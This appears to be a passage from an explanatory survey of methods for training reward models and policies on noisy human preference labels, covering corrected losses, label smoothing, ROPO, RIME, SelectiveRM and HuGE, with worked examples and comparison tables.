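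The volunteers said nothing about 30% of the moves. Treating silence as approval improved learning, even when the researchers had told them it would count as criticism. But the recorded moves were better than random, so approval was a good guess for any move they hadn't judged.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. If someone wrongly approves of the same move three times, the algorithm becomes 98% confident that the move is right. The formula also assumes that "right" means "this is the best action", but people didn't rate the virtual dog that way. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that whether such algorithms converge depends critically on whether the feedback means what the algorithms assume.

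Counting verdicts also requires the learner to return to exactly the same situation, which a robot with continuous movements may never do. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that generalises across similar situations. In simulation, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### Changing the loss

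The loss function in preference training can allow for human error. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assume that 10% of answers are random, which limits the influence of a careless answer. Suppose the reward model scores clip A ten points above clip B, but the person picks B. The ordinary loss is 10. Under the 10% assumption, the predicted chance of choosing B is just over 5%, so the loss is 3.0. Widening the gap between the scores barely changes this loss, so training makes almost no adjustment for that label.

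Label smoothing is another common approach. If ℓ(y) is the loss for the recorded label and ℓ(−y) the loss for the opposite one, smoothing uses

(1 − ε)ℓ(y) + εℓ(−y)

The corrected loss looks similar but subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(−y)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction makes the loss correct on average. Suppose the true label is y, and the recorded label is y with probability 1 − ε and −y with probability ε. In the average over both cases, the two ℓ(−y) terms cancel because their weights are −ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) and +ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε). The weight on ℓ(y) is ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The average is therefore ℓ(y), the loss that clean labels would have given.

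For example, suppose ε is 20% and the model gives the truly better answer a probability of 90%. The clean loss is 0.11. The corrected loss is −0.63 when the recorded label is right and 3.03 when it is wrong, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03, which is also 0.11, allowing for rounding. But the corrected loss varies more between labels than the ordinary loss, which is 0.11 for a right label and 2.30 for a wrong one. With few labels, this extra variation can outweigh the benefit of the correction.

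Smoothing makes the model's predictions less confident but doesn't correct for flipped labels. Suppose people prefer an answer 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped at random, so that 74% of the recorded labels favour it. The table shows what a model would predict with unlimited data.

| Noise rate the designer assumes | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 74% |
| 10% | 69% | 80% |
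| 20% (the true rate) | 64% | 90% |
| 30% | 60% | No limit |

Random flips have already pulled the preference towards 50%, and smoothing pulls it closer still. The corrected loss restores the original preference only if the assumed noise rate is right. If the assumed rate is too low, the predictions stay too close to 50%. If the assumed rate is above 26% in this example, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so only early stopping or some other limit prevents extreme confidence. Overestimating the noise does less harm when preferences are weaker. For example, a true preference of 60% would be estimated as 65% if the designer assumed 30% noise.

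### Giving disputed labels less weight

Robust DPO applies the corrected loss to direct preference optimisation, and conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing. Liang and colleagues compared both with ROPO, their own method, which doesn't require an exact noise rate. It works as follows:

1. The language model trains on the preference pairs with a loss that gives less weight to labels it strongly contradicts.
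2. The program removes the pairs with the highest losses, 20% of the total in the main experiments.
3. For each removed pair, the model writes new answers. The program pairs these with the original answers, marks the originals as better, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss.
4. Training continues on the revised data, and the cycle repeats.

Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the model contradicts most, whereas ROPO gives such labels less weight. If the model scores the rejected answer three points above the chosen one, the label's weight in DPO is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model scores equally. At ROPO's main setting, the corresponding weights are about 0.39 and 1.0.

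ROPO allows for an inconsistent teacher by adding a term to its loss equal to the probability the model gives to the opposite label. That probability can't exceed 1, so one wrong label can't dominate the term. Liang and colleagues prove that randomly flipping labels at a rate below 50% doesn't change the best prediction for this term. But that prediction is always 100% for whichever answer most people prefer, even if only 60% of them do. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly so that the model can still learn weaker preferences as less than certain.

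The researchers flipped labels at random in three datasets and trained two models on each. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on two of the datasets. The percentages are how often GPT-4 preferred the model's output to a reference. For chat, the reference was an older model's answer, and for summarising it was the summary that human raters preferred.

| Method | Chat, no flips | Chat, 40% flipped | Summaries, no flips | Summaries, 40% flipped |
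|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| cDPO (smoothing) | 76.3% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 49.4% |
| Robust DPO | 87.0% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 75.8% |

Across all six combinations of model and dataset, robust DPO scored 0.6 to 3.6 points lower than DPO when the researchers flipped no labels, and 0.5 to 10.8 points higher when they flipped 40% of them. The correction therefore seems worthwhile only when labels are very noisy. Errors already in the data also make ε hard to set, because they raise the true error rate above the share of labels the researchers flipped.

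ROPO's large lead on summaries, even without added flips, may not come only from handling noise. Liang and colleagues attribute it to errors already in the dataset, but ROPO's third step, which adds new answers, also gives it training pairs that the other methods lack. In chat, where they tested the steps separately, the new loss alone raised the result with 40% flips from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering raised it to 88.1%. Adding new answers then lowered it slightly. Without added flips, the loss and filter together scored 89.4%, just below DPO, and adding new answers put ROPO ahead. The third step also assumes that the original answers are better than the model's own, which becomes less likely as the model improves.

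### Sorting labels while a robot learns

Robots trained on preferences often have only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, and their behaviour changes as they learn. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, designed a filter for these conditions:

1. Before the teacher gives any labels, the robot practises reaching unfamiliar positions, and the reward model learns to predict how unfamiliar each position is. This is the warm start.
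2. The teacher labels pairs of clips, and the reward model predicts each label.
3. The program keeps labels whose loss is below a threshold that changes during training.
4. It reverses any label with a loss above 6.9, which means that the reward model gave it less than one chance in a thousand.
5. It ignores the labels in between and trains the reward model on the rest.

The threshold is based on the lowest loss an incorrect label could have. If no correct label has a loss above 0.1, the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%, so the opposite label has a probability below 10% and a loss of at least 2.35. RIME estimates this boundary from the highest loss among the labels it accepted as correct in the previous update. It adds a tolerance that shrinks over time, because new behaviour can raise the loss of correct labels. The reasoning fails when two clips are almost equally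 good, and Li and colleagues found that errors on similar clips could make RIME perform worse than using no filter.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with simpler corrections to PEBBLE, the algorithm RIME builds on. A script flipped 30% of the labels at random. The first two columns are scores and the last two are success rates.

| Method | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Pressing a button | Hammering |
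|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| PEBBLE with mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| PEBBLE without the highest-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Smoothing barely helped here either. Mean absolute error, which for two options is equivalent to the term that ROPO adds, helped a lot on one task and slightly on another. Dropping the labels with the highest losses came close to RIME on two tasks. However, the researchers let that filter drop up to 30% of labels, exactly the true noise rate, which a designer wouldn't normally know. Results also varied widely between runs, especially for hammering.

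The warm start mattered most when labels were scarce. On the walker, which had 1,000 labels, the warm start alone raised the score from 431 to 483 and sorting alone raised it to 457, but using both raised it to 741. An untrained reward model can't reliably identify wrong labels, and its early sorting mistakes affect what it learns next. On the button task, which had 20,000 labels, sorting alone raised success from 22% to 65%.

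Filtering didn't remove the need for more data. With 500 labels, RIME's walker scored 909 at a noise rate of 10% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% noise raised the score only to 741.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. From 100 labels, RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been random flips, the 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four clean ones, by the (1 − 2ε)² measure. Four labels are unlikely to be enough to teach a backflip, so many of the disagreements were probably near-ties or reasonable differences in judgement. The test therefore shows that RIME can work with novices, but doesn't show that it can cope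 with 40% random noise.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

In 2026, Pan and colleagues proposed SelectiveRM, a method for errors that are more common on some items than on others. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of items. Here the sets are the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions, and each item is a prompt with one answer, labelled good or bad. The method repeats these steps:

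1. A language model that doesn't change during training turns each item into a vector representing its meaning.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every item.
3. The program calculates the cost of matching each label with each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two items' vectors plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
4. It finds the cheapest overall matching for a fixed share of the data, such as 80%, and leaves the rest unmatched.
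5. The reward model trains only on the matched labels and predictions.

Suppose one of several nearly identical answers is labeled "bad", and the model gives each of them a 90% chance of being good. Matching the "bad" label with any of those predictions carries a penalty of at least 2.30, compared with only 0.11 for a "good" label on the same answer. Matching the "bad" label with an answer that the model considers bad may carry an even higher penalty, because that answer is about something else. The program will therefore probably leave the label out.

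This method works if correct labels agree with those of similar items, so it can remove a correct label from a real exception, such as a recipe that differs from a safe one by a single poisonous ingredient. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. The designer also has to choose what share of labels to match. The best share is roughly one minus the noise rate, ε, so the designer still has to estimate ε.

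The paper compares 15 existing cleaning methods and its own on the same preference data. The researchers flipped labels in three training sets and left the test sets unchanged. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain, for some of these methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
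| F-correction (adjusts the loss for estimated error rates) | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-Teaching (selects labels with low loss) | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE (estimates a range of labels for each item) | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM had the highest R² on every dataset, but its lead over ILDE was small, and ILDE had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer. The choice of method mattered much more on HelpSteer than on UltraFeedback. Much of the benefit came from being able to leave some labels unmatched. On HelpSteer, a version that could do this but didn't use the items' meaning reached an R² of 0.279, compared with 0.259 for a version that used meaning but had to match every label.

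Better reward models led to modestly safer chatbots. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher on three safety tests, graded by another language model, when trained with SelectiveRM than with a reward model that didn't correct for noisy labels. The team that designed SelectiveRM ran the comparison using artificially flipped labels, so an independent test on naturally noisy labels would be stronger evidence.

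### Letting people choose only where to look

A learner can also use human answers without training its policy to satisfy them. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, use comparisons only to direct exploration. Their method, HuGE, works as follows:

1. A person sees two situations the robot has reached and picks the one closer to the goal.
2. A network learns from these choices, through the Bradley-Terry formula, to estimate how far each situation is from the goal.
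3. The program picks a situation the robot has already reached, usually one with a short estimated distance. The robot goes back there and tries random actions.
4. The program treats each recording as a demonstration of how to reach wherever the robot ended up. The policy learns from these recordings by imitation.

A learning algorithm can allow for an inconsistent teacher by letting outcomes decide what the learner copies. If a robot tries to open a cupboard but reaches the kettle, the recording still shows correctly how to reach the kettle. A wrong comparison from the teacher can send the robot to explore the wrong corner, but it can't make the policy treat that corner as the goal. The program also occasionally picks situations that seem far from the goal, so a mistaken estimate doesn't rule out the right route. Fine-tuning a dialogue guide on its successful conversations applies the same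 principle.

Torne and colleagues recruited 109 people in 13 countries to guide a robot in a simulated kitchen. The participants gave 2,678 answers, about 25 each, and the robot learned better from them than from a script's answers. The researchers think people's answers may have contained more information than the script's simple reward function. The robot also learned better from the crowd than from a group of four people, but the four gave only 1,670 answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more teachers.

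In simulation, adding a lot of noise to the answers slowed learning, but the robot still found a solution. Torne and colleagues also used the method on a real robot arm, which started each task from five demonstrations. It received about 130 answers over 20 hours for moving an object and 150 over six hours for drawing.

This protection applies only to tasks where the program can recognise when it has reached the goal. A chatbot can't learn tact this way, because only people can judge whether a reply was tactful. A robot may also take too long to reach its goal if misleading answers keep sending it in the wrong direction.

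### What each method needs to know

The filtering methods treat disagreement with the model, or with similar items, as a sign of error. Like Cleanlab, they therefore miss mistakes that most teachers share. They can also mistake a correct but unusual label for an error. If most clerks had Tomas's habit of booking for two, a filter like RIME's could reverse a correct label from a new clerk who asks how many people are coming.

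| Method | What the designer must supply | Errors it suits | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | The teacher's reliability, C | Independent mistakes | 26 volunteers |
| Corrected loss (robust DPO) | The noise rate, ε | Random flips | None in Liang and colleagues' comparison |
| ROPO | The share of pairs to remove | Random flips | Artificial flips only |
| RIME | Settings for the two thresholds | Flips on pairs with a clear winner | Five students |
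| SelectiveRM | The share of labels to match | Labels that contradict similar items | Artificial flips only |
| HuGE | A goal the program can recognise | Many kinds, at the cost of slower learning | 109 online annotators |

A designer who knows only that labels are somewhat noisy has little reason to start with the corrected loss, which did worse than plain DPO when the researchers added no flipped labels. The designer can use repeated labels and control items to find out how often people err and on which kinds of item. If the errors fall mostly on near-ties, leaving the labels as they are may be safer than filtering them.
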